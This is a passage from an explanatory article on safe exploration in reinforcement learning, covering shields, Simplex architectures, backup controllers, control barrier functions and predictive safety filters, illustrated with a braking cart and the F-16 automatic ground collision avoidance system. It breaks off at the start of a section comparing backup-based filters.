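# Shields and Backup Controllers for Learning Agents That Explore

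## The problem and the parts of the design

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program improves through trial and error. The program acts, observes the result and adjusts. Errors in a computer game do no damage, but some errors on a robot or a drone wreck the machine or injure someone, and later learning can't undo that. One way to let a program learn on such machines anyway is to split the work between a learning program that experiments and a separate, usually simpler controller that takes over when an experiment is about to lead to a situation from which the system can't recover. Such arrangements have several names (shields, safety filters, backup controllers, run time assurance), partly because several fields developed them independently.

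### Learning by trial and error

The program, or agent, interacts with its environment in a loop. Its goal is to find a rule for acting that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). A state s describes the current situation, such as the position of a self-driving car or the health of a patient. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left or prescribing a drug. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward r(s, a) scores the step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

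A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes earlier rewards count for more than later ones. Learning often proceeds in episodes, which are runs of limited length that each begin from a fresh starting state.

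An agent that knew P and r could compute the best policy without acting. A learning agent doesn't know P, and its only data come from its own actions. It therefore has to spend some of its time on actions that look second-best, because they may turn out to be better. Researchers measure the resulting loss as regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned while learning.

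The standard way to choose what to try is optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a general form of it, in which the agent considers all the environments that are still plausible given the data (the confidence set), finds the most favourable one, and acts as if it were the real one.

Suppose an optimistic agent has tried action A 225 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and action B only 9 times, with an average of 0.50. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so say that A's true value lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and B's between 0.25 and 0.75. Going by averages, the agent would pick A, but it compares the upper ends, 0.65 and 0.75, and picks B. If B's average stays at 0.50, its upper end falls below 0.65 after 17 more trials, and the agent returns to A having lost about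 1.7 units of reward. If B is really worth 0.70, the agent has found a better action and keeps it. An action can have a high upper end because it has earned high rewards or because the agent has hardly tried it, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) counts either as a good reason to choose it.

As long as the intervals contain the true values, an optimistic choice is guaranteed to fall short of the best action by no more than the width of its own interval. This guarantee is central to the analysis in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). B's interval is 0.50 wide, so a single trial of B loses at most 0.50 on average compared with the best action, and each trial narrows the interval.

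### Where the bargain breaks

All this assumes that the agent will still be able to use the information. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that conventional algorithms rely on ergodicity, the assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The assumption fails for a cart that goes through a wall and can't get back to its starting line. Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the assumption in 2012 and instead required that their agent always be able to return to its initial safe state.

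If each trial of action B carries a 2% chance of destroying the machine, the 17 extra trials together carry a chance of about 29%. The optimistic rule does not account for this risk. It uses only the upper end of the interval, and it favours B precisely because the agent knows little about B. Subtracting a large penalty for accidents does not solve the problem either, because an agent that starts out ignorant may have to cause the accident to discover the penalty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) adds that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

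A pessimistic agent judges each action as if the least favourable plausible environment were the real one. It compares 0.55 for A with 0.25 for B, picks A, and goes on picking A for ever, even if B is worth 0.70. An agent that is pessimistic about everything therefore stops learning. In the designs that matter here, the agent is optimistic about reward, and a separate part of the design is pessimistic about danger. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores optimistically and falls back pessimistically on a conservative policy prepared in advance. They treat reward and safety differently because people can put up with poor performance while an agent learns, but safety has to hold in every episode.

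### Learner, monitor, fallback, safety model

Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safety filter as a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks proposed actions, and a scheme for intervening when the monitor rejects one. The design has four parts if we treat the intervention scheme as part of the monitor and add the learning agent being filtered and the assumptions behind the filter.

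The learner explores, improves its policy and proposes an action at every step. The monitor allows or blocks that action, and the fallback is the controller that acts when the action is blocked. The safety model is the set of assumptions the monitor uses to predict danger: how the system moves, how hard outside disturbances can push it, and which states count as unsafe. All the guarantees depend on the safety model, but it is easy to forget because it isn't a visible part of the machine like a brake.

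The arrangement does not require a learning program. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who blacked out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The pilot took the place of the learner, and the roll and pull-up were the fallback. Simplex designs, which switch from an advanced controller to a verified one, have the same layout, and so do shields, which use a monitor that engineers compute from a finite model.

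### A cart and a wall

A smaller example shows how the parts fit together. A cart at distance x from a wall moves towards it at speed v. The one unsafe event is hitting the wall. The fallback brakes with constant deceleration b until the cart stands still, which takes v/b seconds and v²/(2b) metres. The fallback therefore works if and only if

x ≥ v²/(2b)

At v = 4 m/s and b = 2 m/s², the cart needs 4 m to stop. At 8 m/s it needs 16 m, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

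If the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, a sensor that only checks for contact will report no problem. But even if the fallback brakes from this instant, the cart will hit the wall one second later at 2 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues, who also use a car and a wall as an example, call these inevitable collision states; their extreme case is a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous, as distinct from unsafe, when the environment can force an unsafe state from there whatever the agent does. A monitor that waits for an unsafe state therefore acts too late. It has to act at the edge of the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

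Those states form the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback, if started immediately, avoids every unsafe state and ends where the system can stay safe. A stationary cart can stay where it is indefinitely, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its fallback end in a safe loiter circle. The stationary cart and the loitering aeroplane are each in an invariant set, a set of states that a system under a given controller never leaves once it is inside.

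For the cart, the whole recoverable set is invariant under braking. The margin, x − v²/(2b), is the distance that would remain in front of the cart if it braked to a stop now. During braking, x and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v, so the margin stays constant, and a cart that starts braking with a margin of zero or more stays recoverable. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors this same margin and mixes in braking when it falls below a threshold.

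Suppose the monitor acts every half second, and the cart is 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s. It needs 4 m to stop, so it has a margin of 2 m. The learner, which has been rewarded for going fast, proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The monitor uses the safety model to predict that in half a second the cart would be 3.75 m from the wall at 5 m/s. Stopping from there would take 6.25 m, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the fallback brakes instead. This leaves the cart 4.25 m from the wall at 3 m/s, still with a 2 m margin. If the learner had proposed coasting, the monitor would have allowed it, because the cart would have ended the step 4 m from the wall at 4 m/s, with just enough room to stop. On the next step, the monitor could have allowed only full braking.

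The argument for safety is by induction. Every action that passes the check leads to a recoverable state, so the fallback is still available at the next step. Wang and colleagues state that, for this argument to hold, the system must start inside the set that the fallback keeps invariant, and the filter must reject every action that fails the check. The argument does not depend on how the learner chooses actions. Hobbs and colleagues regard this as a main attraction, because engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes, as a learner constantly does.

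### Three meanings of "safe"

So far, "safe" has meant that the cart never touches the wall. Researchers also use the word for at least two weaker guarantees, and Wachi and colleagues give the formal definitions.

Under the strict guarantee, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is zero. Könighofer and colleagues obtain this guarantee by treating the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model permits. They concede that the guarantee can be unrealistic, since a delivery drone may not be able to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough.

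A chance constraint is looser. It requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state at any time during an episode to be at most some δ. The limit applies to each episode separately, so the risk accumulates over many episodes. If δ is 1% and an agent has exactly a 1% chance of reaching an unsafe state in each of 100 independent episodes, it has a 63% chance of reaching one at least once.

A cost budget instead assigns a cost c to each step and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay below d. It is among the most popular versions, largely because the total cost has the same mathematical form as the total reward, so the usual learning methods still apply. It is also the furthest from the everyday meaning of "safe". If each step in an unsafe state costs 1, a policy that spends 50 steps there in 1% of episodes has the same expected cost, 0.5, as a policy that spends a single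 step there in 50% of episodes.

One of the two weaker promises implies the other. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.01 expected unsafe steps caps that probability at 1%. A 1% cap on the probability doesn't guarantee that budget, however, and Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two are not equivalent. They coincide when the first unsafe step ends the episode, as a crash would, because then there is at most one to count. This holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as a crash at the start, so an agent could meet a discounted budget by crashing late.

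Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. Many methods that use cost budgets aim for a final policy that meets the budget, but Mestres and colleagues observe that these methods generally do not guarantee the constraint throughout learning. This matters for an agent training on a real machine, because training is when it has learned the least.

### What a design has to settle

A monitor that kept the cart parked would satisfy all three definitions, but the learner would learn nothing. Designs also differ in how much exploration they allow. A permissive monitor overrides few actions that would have been safe. A conservative one might require 2 m of spare margin, which would keep a cart moving at 4 m/s out of the stretch between 4 and 6 m from the wall, even though those states are all recoverable. If the best rewards are in those states, the learner will not find them.

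The recoverable set depends on the fallback, and a gentler fallback has a smaller set. At 4 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² doubles the stopping distance from 4 m to 8 m, so the learner loses another 4 m of floor. A fallback that brakes at 2 m/s² lets the learner use that floor safely, provided the brakes can achieve that deceleration.

Könighofer and colleagues stress that all of a shield's guarantees, including the strict promise, depend on its safety model being right. Suppose the floor is dusty and the cart's real deceleration is 1.6 m/s², while the safety model is still set to 2 m/s². The cart now needs 5 m to stop from 4 m/s, but the monitor still accepts states between 4 and 5 m from the wall at that speed, where the cart can no longer stop in time. From 4 m away, even with the fallback braking as hard as it can, the cart hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s.

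## Simplex designs that switch to a verified controller

The cart's monitor and brake follow a pattern that control engineers worked out in the 1990s for a problem unrelated to learning. Factories and armed forces were running outdated software because they were afraid to replace it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a production process and showed on a pilot plant that the improvement worked. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had shut the process down.

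Sha and colleagues designed the Simplex architecture, which lets new control software run on the live system while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. The standard protection at the time, running the same program on several computers and following the majority, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the old majority outvoted the new version. If they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new program brought the system down. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox. They avoided it by requiring the two controllers only to meet the same safety requirements, not to agree, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive.

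They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and add any bug they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. The architecture also covered a less obvious failure, in which a new program takes up too much processor time. Engineers could give the trusted controller a higher priority so that it always had time to compute.

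Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the simplex design to a standard semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). Sha restated the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes its aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

### Finding the set

For the braking cart, the invariant set followed from the stopping distance. Most machines are harder, but a standard method exists for linear systems, in which the rate of change of the state s is a weighted sum of the state variables and the control inputs u:

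ṡ = As + Bu, with the fallback u = Ks

The engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that never rises while the fallback is in control. The usual candidate is L(s) = sᵀPs, where the matrix P makes L positive everywhere except at the resting point. L never rises if

(A + BK)ᵀP + P(A + BK) ⪯ 0

which means that the rate of change of L is zero or negative in every state. The states with L(s) ≤ c then form an ellipsoid, and the system cannot leave it under the fallback, because L would have to rise.

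Suppose a fallback controller holds a cart midway between two walls, each 1 m from the midpoint. If p is the cart's distance from the midpoint and v is its velocity, the controller accelerates it at −4p − 2v. The function L = 4p² + v² changes at the rate −4v², so it never rises. The largest ellipse that stays between the walls is L ≤ 4, which allows a speed of 2 m/s at the midpoint and zero at a wall. Inside that ellipse, the controller sometimes requires an acceleration of 5.7 m/s². If the motor can deliver only 4 m/s², the engineers have to lower the limit to L ≤ 2, which keeps the cart within 0.71 m of the midpoint.

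*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), a paper on cyber-physical systems (machines under computer control), describes how engineers can obtain both the fallback and the boundary for a linear system by solving a linear matrix inequality, a type of optimisation problem that standard software handles. A boundary obtained this way can exclude safe states. A cart at p = 0.9 m moving back towards the midpoint at 1 m/s has L = 4.24, so it lies outside the ellipse L ≤ 4, although the fallback would bring it to rest without letting it touch a wall. A monitor that uses the ellipse overrides the learner there unnecessarily.

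### Half a second of full throttle

The cart's monitor has so far predicted the result of one proposed action. A stricter monitor accounts for every action the learner could take before the next check, and switches to the fallback if any of them could move the system out of the set.

Take the cart with a single wall again, moving at 4 m/s and able to stop in 4 m (b = 2 m/s²), with a control period T of 0.5 s and a throttle that adds at most a = 1 m/s². If the monitor lets the learner continue and the learner opens the throttle fully, the cart covers 2.125 m before the next check and reaches 4.5 m/s, from which it needs 5.0625 m to stop. The monitor can leave the learner in control only if

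x ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 2.125 + 5.0625 ≈ 7.19 m

That is 3.19 m more than the stopping distance. The cart would cover 2 m in half a second without throttle, and the throttle adds 0.125 m. The remaining 1.06 m is the extra braking distance from the higher speed. A monitor with a 4 m limit would let the learner continue at 4.1 m from the wall. If the learner then applied full throttle, the cart would hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s even if the brakes worked perfectly.

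Faster checking recovers most of this floor. With a period of 0.01 s the additional distance shrinks from 3.19 m to about 6 cm.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the check. Engineers can shrink the set in advance by the furthest the state could move in one period, or the monitor can either simulate the proposed action for one step or compute every state the system could reach. If the cart's monitor simulates the proposal, only full throttle needs the whole 7.19 m. Shrinking the set in advance avoids simulation during operation but treats every proposal as the worst case.

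### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues note that the original Simplex design took control away from a new program after it proposed one unrecoverable action, and someone had to re-enable the program by hand. This makes sense for a faulty upgrade, but a learner routinely proposes such actions, so the rule would soon stop it from exploring.

Neural Simplex automatically returns control from the fallback controller to the learner. The condition for returning control has to be stricter than the condition for letting the learner keep it, or the two controllers would alternate rapidly at the boundary. In one case study, a simulated rover drives to a target among 12 round obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The learner gets control back once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which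 rules out another handover for the next four steps.

The second change is retraining. While the fallback drives, the learner keeps proposing actions, which the rover does not carry out. The software simulates one step of each proposal and adds the result to the training data. A proposal that would have left the recoverable set receives a penalty of 20,000 points, while reaching the target earns 10,000. This lets the learner train on its own mistakes. A learner trained only on the corrected actions may come to depend on the monitor.

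The rover's monitor switched to the fallback controller in 456 of 10,000 runs. Phan and colleagues then tested the learner without its monitor from 1,000 starting positions, before and after retraining. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the learner proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, presumably because those updates concentrated on the places where the learner went wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout, so the test does not show how the rover would perform with a different obstacle layout.

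Their other main study concerns a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. The fallback turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the learner, and the monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs, then in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the monitor, the original learner reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained one did so in none. "Unrecoverable" covers only low blood sugar here. Stopping the insulin doesn't help a patient whose blood sugar is too high, so the guarantee doesn't cover that danger and the learner has to prevent it.

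### A fallback that nobody has verified

Neural Simplex still requires engineers to verify the fallback controller in advance. Many good controllers, including neural networks and programs that plan by searching, are too hard to verify. Black-Box Simplex, the design in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, allows an unverified fallback because its monitor checks each plan the fallback produces.

A plan consists of the learner's next action followed by backup actions that end in a state where the system can stay safe. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the system carries out the learner's action and the monitor stores the backup actions. Otherwise, the system follows the backup actions stored from the last safe plan.

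Suppose the cart is 8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the plan is half a second of full throttle followed by braking to a stop. The cart would travel 7.19 m, so the monitor accepts the plan. Half a second later, the cart is 5.875 m from the wall at 4.5 m/s. The same plan would now take 8.6 m, so the monitor rejects it, and the cart carries out the braking stored from the first plan. It stops 0.81 m from the wall. The outcome would have been the same if a bug had made the planner output nonsense at the second check.

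The case studies in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* are simulations. In one with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and the stored plans kept the robots apart. In another, neural networks steered groups of F-16s. Three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other without the design and no closer than 1,602 feet with it. With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet. The paper also proves that the system stays safe, but the proof depends on the monitor rather than the fallback. The monitor must predict entire plans correctly and finish before the next action is due. Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, two related designs, also check a backup manoeuvre as the system runs.

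### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulled the unconscious student pilot out of his dive in 2016, has a long service record. It is meant to keep pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position by GPS, projects its path over a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The pull-up reaches five times the force of gravity before the system returns control to the pilot.

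Six earlier systems on the F-16 had only warned the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they had not changed the accident rate and that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS too, so its designers had to keep needless interventions rare. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives the three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*, the system does nothing if there is doubt about whether the danger is real or whether a recovery would help.

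To find out what pilots would tolerate, the designers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these flights the designers derived a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment when a full-performance recovery would clear the ground. The system has to act within that interval. Earlier designers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide because it doesn't distinguish an aircraft flying low over a plain from one diving at it.

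The cart's monitor has the same timing problem. At 4 m/s, the one-period check can take control 3.19 m before braking becomes necessary, or about 0.8 s early. That would be too early for a driver who tolerates interventions at most half a second before they are needed.

The designers tested the system in more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 project, and later adjusted its path predictions and altitude buffers to further reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system. Before it entered service, DefenceTalk reported that the Air Force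 expected it to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining life, and even the lower count already exceeds that. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is about to start installing it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This is good evidence that a monitor with a simple fallback can work for years outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence that one would protect a learner that explores. Pilots rarely head for the ground, and the designers intended the system to prevent up to 98% of past accidents of this kind. An exploring learner might test the boundary thousands of times a day, so the failures it doesn't prevent would matter much more. Lyons and colleagues worried that even pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them.

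### Learned controllers since 2025

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, put the design around a learned controller for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The fallback steers towards a point 1 m ahead and never exceeds 0.5 m/s. The researchers simulated it from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each to find where it could be trusted. They then tested two learned controllers, one fully trained and one whose training they had cut short so that it would misbehave. On a simulated square track, each controller completed 30 runs:

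| Controller | Furthest from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Fully trained learner alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained learner with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained learner alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained learner with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept both learners within the limit, but the combined systems were hardly faster than the fallback and strayed further from the path. Much of this comes from Jäger and colleagues' rule for returning control, which makes the fallback drive for at least 12.45 s after each handover, the longest it took to settle in any relevant simulation. At 0.5 m/s that is about 6 m, on a track whose straight stretches are only 7.5 or 10 m long. On a gently curving track the fully trained learner kept its speed, 0.543 m/s with Simplex against 0.544 m/s without, because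 there was little need for the monitor to intervene. These results illustrate why Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance does not replace having some confidence in the main controller.

The 0.936 m also shows that the simulations can underestimate how far the robot strays. They had indicated a maximum of 0.681 m once the fallback took over, but their random paths did not include corners as sharp as those on the square track. The spare margin was large enough to cover the difference this time.

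*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can interpret camera images or plan a route. The model could propose anything, but it would control the machine only while the monitor found that the conditions for safe operation still held. The monitor would respond to a small violation by blocking or modifying a single action, and to a serious one by switching to a verified controller that brakes, hovers or aborts the mission. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment with the full design.

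The hardest part of the proposal is what the monitor can observe. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the state of the plant was observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum with a sensor on its hinge. In the systems Zheng and colleagues consider, a neural network turns camera images into a list of objects and distances, and the monitor relies on that list. They want the network to report "unknown" when its confidence is low, so that the monitor can treat missing information as a reason to intervene. If the network misses a pedestrian with high confidence, the monitor won't trigger the brake, even if the monitor is correct and the brake is verified.

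## Checking a backup manoeuvre before every action

Simplex engineers usually calculate the set of trusted states in advance, but this set can leave out safe states, as the cart's ellipse did. For complicated machines, the calculation may not be feasible. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard numerical method for finding the largest possible set, becomes impractical beyond four or five state variables, while the paper's quadrotor model has 16.

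The monitor doesn't need the full set of safe states, because at each step it only has to classify the state that the next action would lead to. It can do that by simulating the fallback from that state, much as Black-Box Simplex simulates plans from an unverified planner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this approach is also easier to adapt to change, since engineers can update the simulation when an obstacle moves instead of recomputing the set.

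### Why one safe step leads to another

Some notation makes the induction argument for the cart exact and extends it to other machines. Let C be the set of all states that are not unsafe, and let S₀ be a small part of C that is invariant under the fallback. For the cart, S₀ is every position at which it stands still without touching the wall. Let F_t(s) be the state that the machine reaches if the fallback drives for t seconds from state s, and let H be the number of seconds the monitor simulates. The recoverable set is then

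R = { s : F_t(s) ∈ C for all t from 0 to H, and F_H(s) ∈ S₀ }

The horizon H affects which states are in R. If H = 2 s and the brakes decelerate the cart at 2 m/s², the cart can stop within the simulation only from 4 m/s or less. A cart moving at 5 m/s is therefore outside R even if the wall is 100 m away.

Suppose the machine is in R and the monitor checks every Δ seconds. The monitor accepts the learner's action only if a simulation shows that the machine will stay in C for the next Δ seconds and end in R. If it rejects the action, the fallback drives for Δ seconds along a path that stays in C. Continuing the fallback from there would bring the machine to S₀ after H − Δ more seconds and keep it there for the remaining Δ seconds, so the state after this step is also in R. In both cases the machine stays in C and is in R at the next check. A machine that starts in R therefore stays safe indefinitely,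 although the monitor never simulates more than Δ + H seconds ahead.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives this proof for machines that move in discrete steps, assuming that the simulation is exact. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a computer checks the path only at sample points, so it could miss a brief violation between them. They also warn that predictions become less accurate as the backup manoeuvre gets longer.

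### Accept, adjust or switch later

Three methods use this simulation in different ways. Let L_t(s) be the state the machine reaches from s after the learner drives for t seconds. A switching time T is valid if the machine stays in C while the learner drives for T seconds and the fallback then drives for H seconds, and the machine's final state is in S₀.

Model predictive shielding, Bastani's method, tests a single switching time, T = Δ. If that time is valid, the learner's action goes ahead, and otherwise the fallback acts. The cart's monitor in the half-second example worked this way. The test requires only the learner's next action, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps. If the simulation takes too long, the monitor can safely reject the action.

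Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole balanced within 0.15 radians of upright. The fallback combined a stabilising controller that worked close to balance with a recovery controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that brought the pole back to that region. Without the recovery controller, the cart barely moved because the monitor kept it within the small set of states where the stabiliser worked. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the unshielded learner stayed safe and travelled further than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, its probability of being in a safe state fell to almost zero, while the shielded learner's stayed at 100%.

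A backup control barrier function adjusts the learner's action instead of accepting or rejecting it. It measures how close the simulated backup manoeuvre would come to failing:

h(s) = min{ smallest value of h_C(F_t(s)) for t from 0 to H, h_S(F_H(s)) }

Here h_C is a safety margin that is zero or more exactly when a state is in C, and h_S does the same for S₀. R is then the set where h(s) ≥ 0. At every step a small optimisation finds the action u closest to the learner's proposal u_L:

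minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the optimisation problem always has a solution inside R, because the fallback's action satisfies the constraint. In practice they impose the constraint at a series of points along the simulated path, which keeps the optimisation simple.

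For the cart, h is the margin x − v²/(2b). If the cart accelerates towards the wall at u, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b). At 6 m from the wall and 4 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², the margin is 2 m. With α = 1 per second, the constraint becomes −4(1 + u/2) + 2 ≥ 0, so u can be at most −1 m/s². If the learner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the cart brakes at 1 m/s², whereas model predictive shielding with half-second checks would brake at the full 2 m/s². If the learner proposes coasting, the cart still brakes at 1 m/s², whereas shielding would let it coast. Neither method is therefore more permissive for every proposal, although raising α to 2 per second would allow coasting here.

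The third method, gatekeeper, searches for the latest valid switching time up to some limit T_max:

T* = the largest valid T between 0 and T_max

*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) stores the resulting plan, which follows the learner for T* seconds and then the fallback. As in Black-Box Simplex, the stored plan stays in force until a new valid one replaces it. In one example, a drone traces the edge of a spreading wildfire. Its fallback is to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, so the set in which the drone can stay safe moves outward too.

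A later switch to the fallback can be valid when an earlier one isn't. Suppose the cart may drive past a fire exit but may not park on the 3 m of floor in front of it. The cart is moving at 4 m/s and is 4 m from the start of that stretch. If the learner drives for another half second and the fallback then brakes, the cart stops 2 m into the stretch, so model predictive shielding rejects the action and stops the cart short of the exit. If the learner drives for a full second before the fallback brakes, the cart stops 1 m beyond the stretch, so gatekeeper lets the cart drive past.

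Halfway through this manoeuvre the cart is outside R, because braking at once would leave it in front of the exit. It stays safe by following the stored plan, including the part in which the learner still drives. The monitor therefore needs the learner's actions for the next second or more in advance. These are easy to get from a fixed controller, but if a learner picks actions at random or updates its policy in the meantime, the machine may have to carry out the stored actions instead of the learner's new ones.

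*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) bounds how much a poor fallback can worsen a plan under this scheme. It measures each plan by its total deviation from the intended path over a fixed period. The stored plan follows the intended path until it switches to the fallback, so all its deviation comes after the switch. Since no plan's total can be below zero, the stored plan's total exceeds the best possible one by at most that amount. The monitor can compute this bound while the machine runs. If the fallback takes the best available path from every switching point, searching over the switching time alone finds the best plan overall.

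### Optimising the backup plan

Engineers can also leave the backup manoeuvre open and let a computer find one at each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. It looks for a sequence of N actions that solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖ subject to sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, uᵢ), every sᵢ ∈ C, and s_N ∈ S₀

where f is the safety model's prediction of the next state and every action must be one the machine can carry out. If some safe plan begins with the learner's action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest first action that a safe plan can begin with. The machine carries out the first action only, and the filter plans again. When it can't find a new plan of full length, it solves a shorter problem that ends when the last full plan would have ended. The rest of that plan is always a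 solution if the model is exact.

At the fire exit, the filter could find the plan "keep going for a second, then brake" even if nobody had designed that fallback. On a wider floor, it could also find a swerve. The learner can therefore visit any state from which some N-step plan reaches S₀, and there can be far more of these states than one fixed fallback allows.

A predictive filter is harder to compute than gatekeeper because it has to choose N actions, usually with nonlinear equations of motion, while gatekeeper searches over one number. Agrawal and Panagou caution that solvers for such problems can be slow or fail without warning. In a simulated formation flight, they found nearly optimal plans with gatekeeper in 1% of the time that a general-purpose solver took.

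Small errors in the model can also leave a predictive filter with no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second optimisation with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the original problem has one too. The 2018 design uses an uncertain model learned from data, surrounds each plan with a widening tube of possible states, and keeps the tube inside the constraints. This lets the learner enter poorly known regions cautiously while remaining safe with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to neural-network models, and *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adjusts the barrier constraints using running estimates of unknown parameters.

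### How often the original controller keeps control

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which each filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. A filter with a larger inactive set is more permissive.

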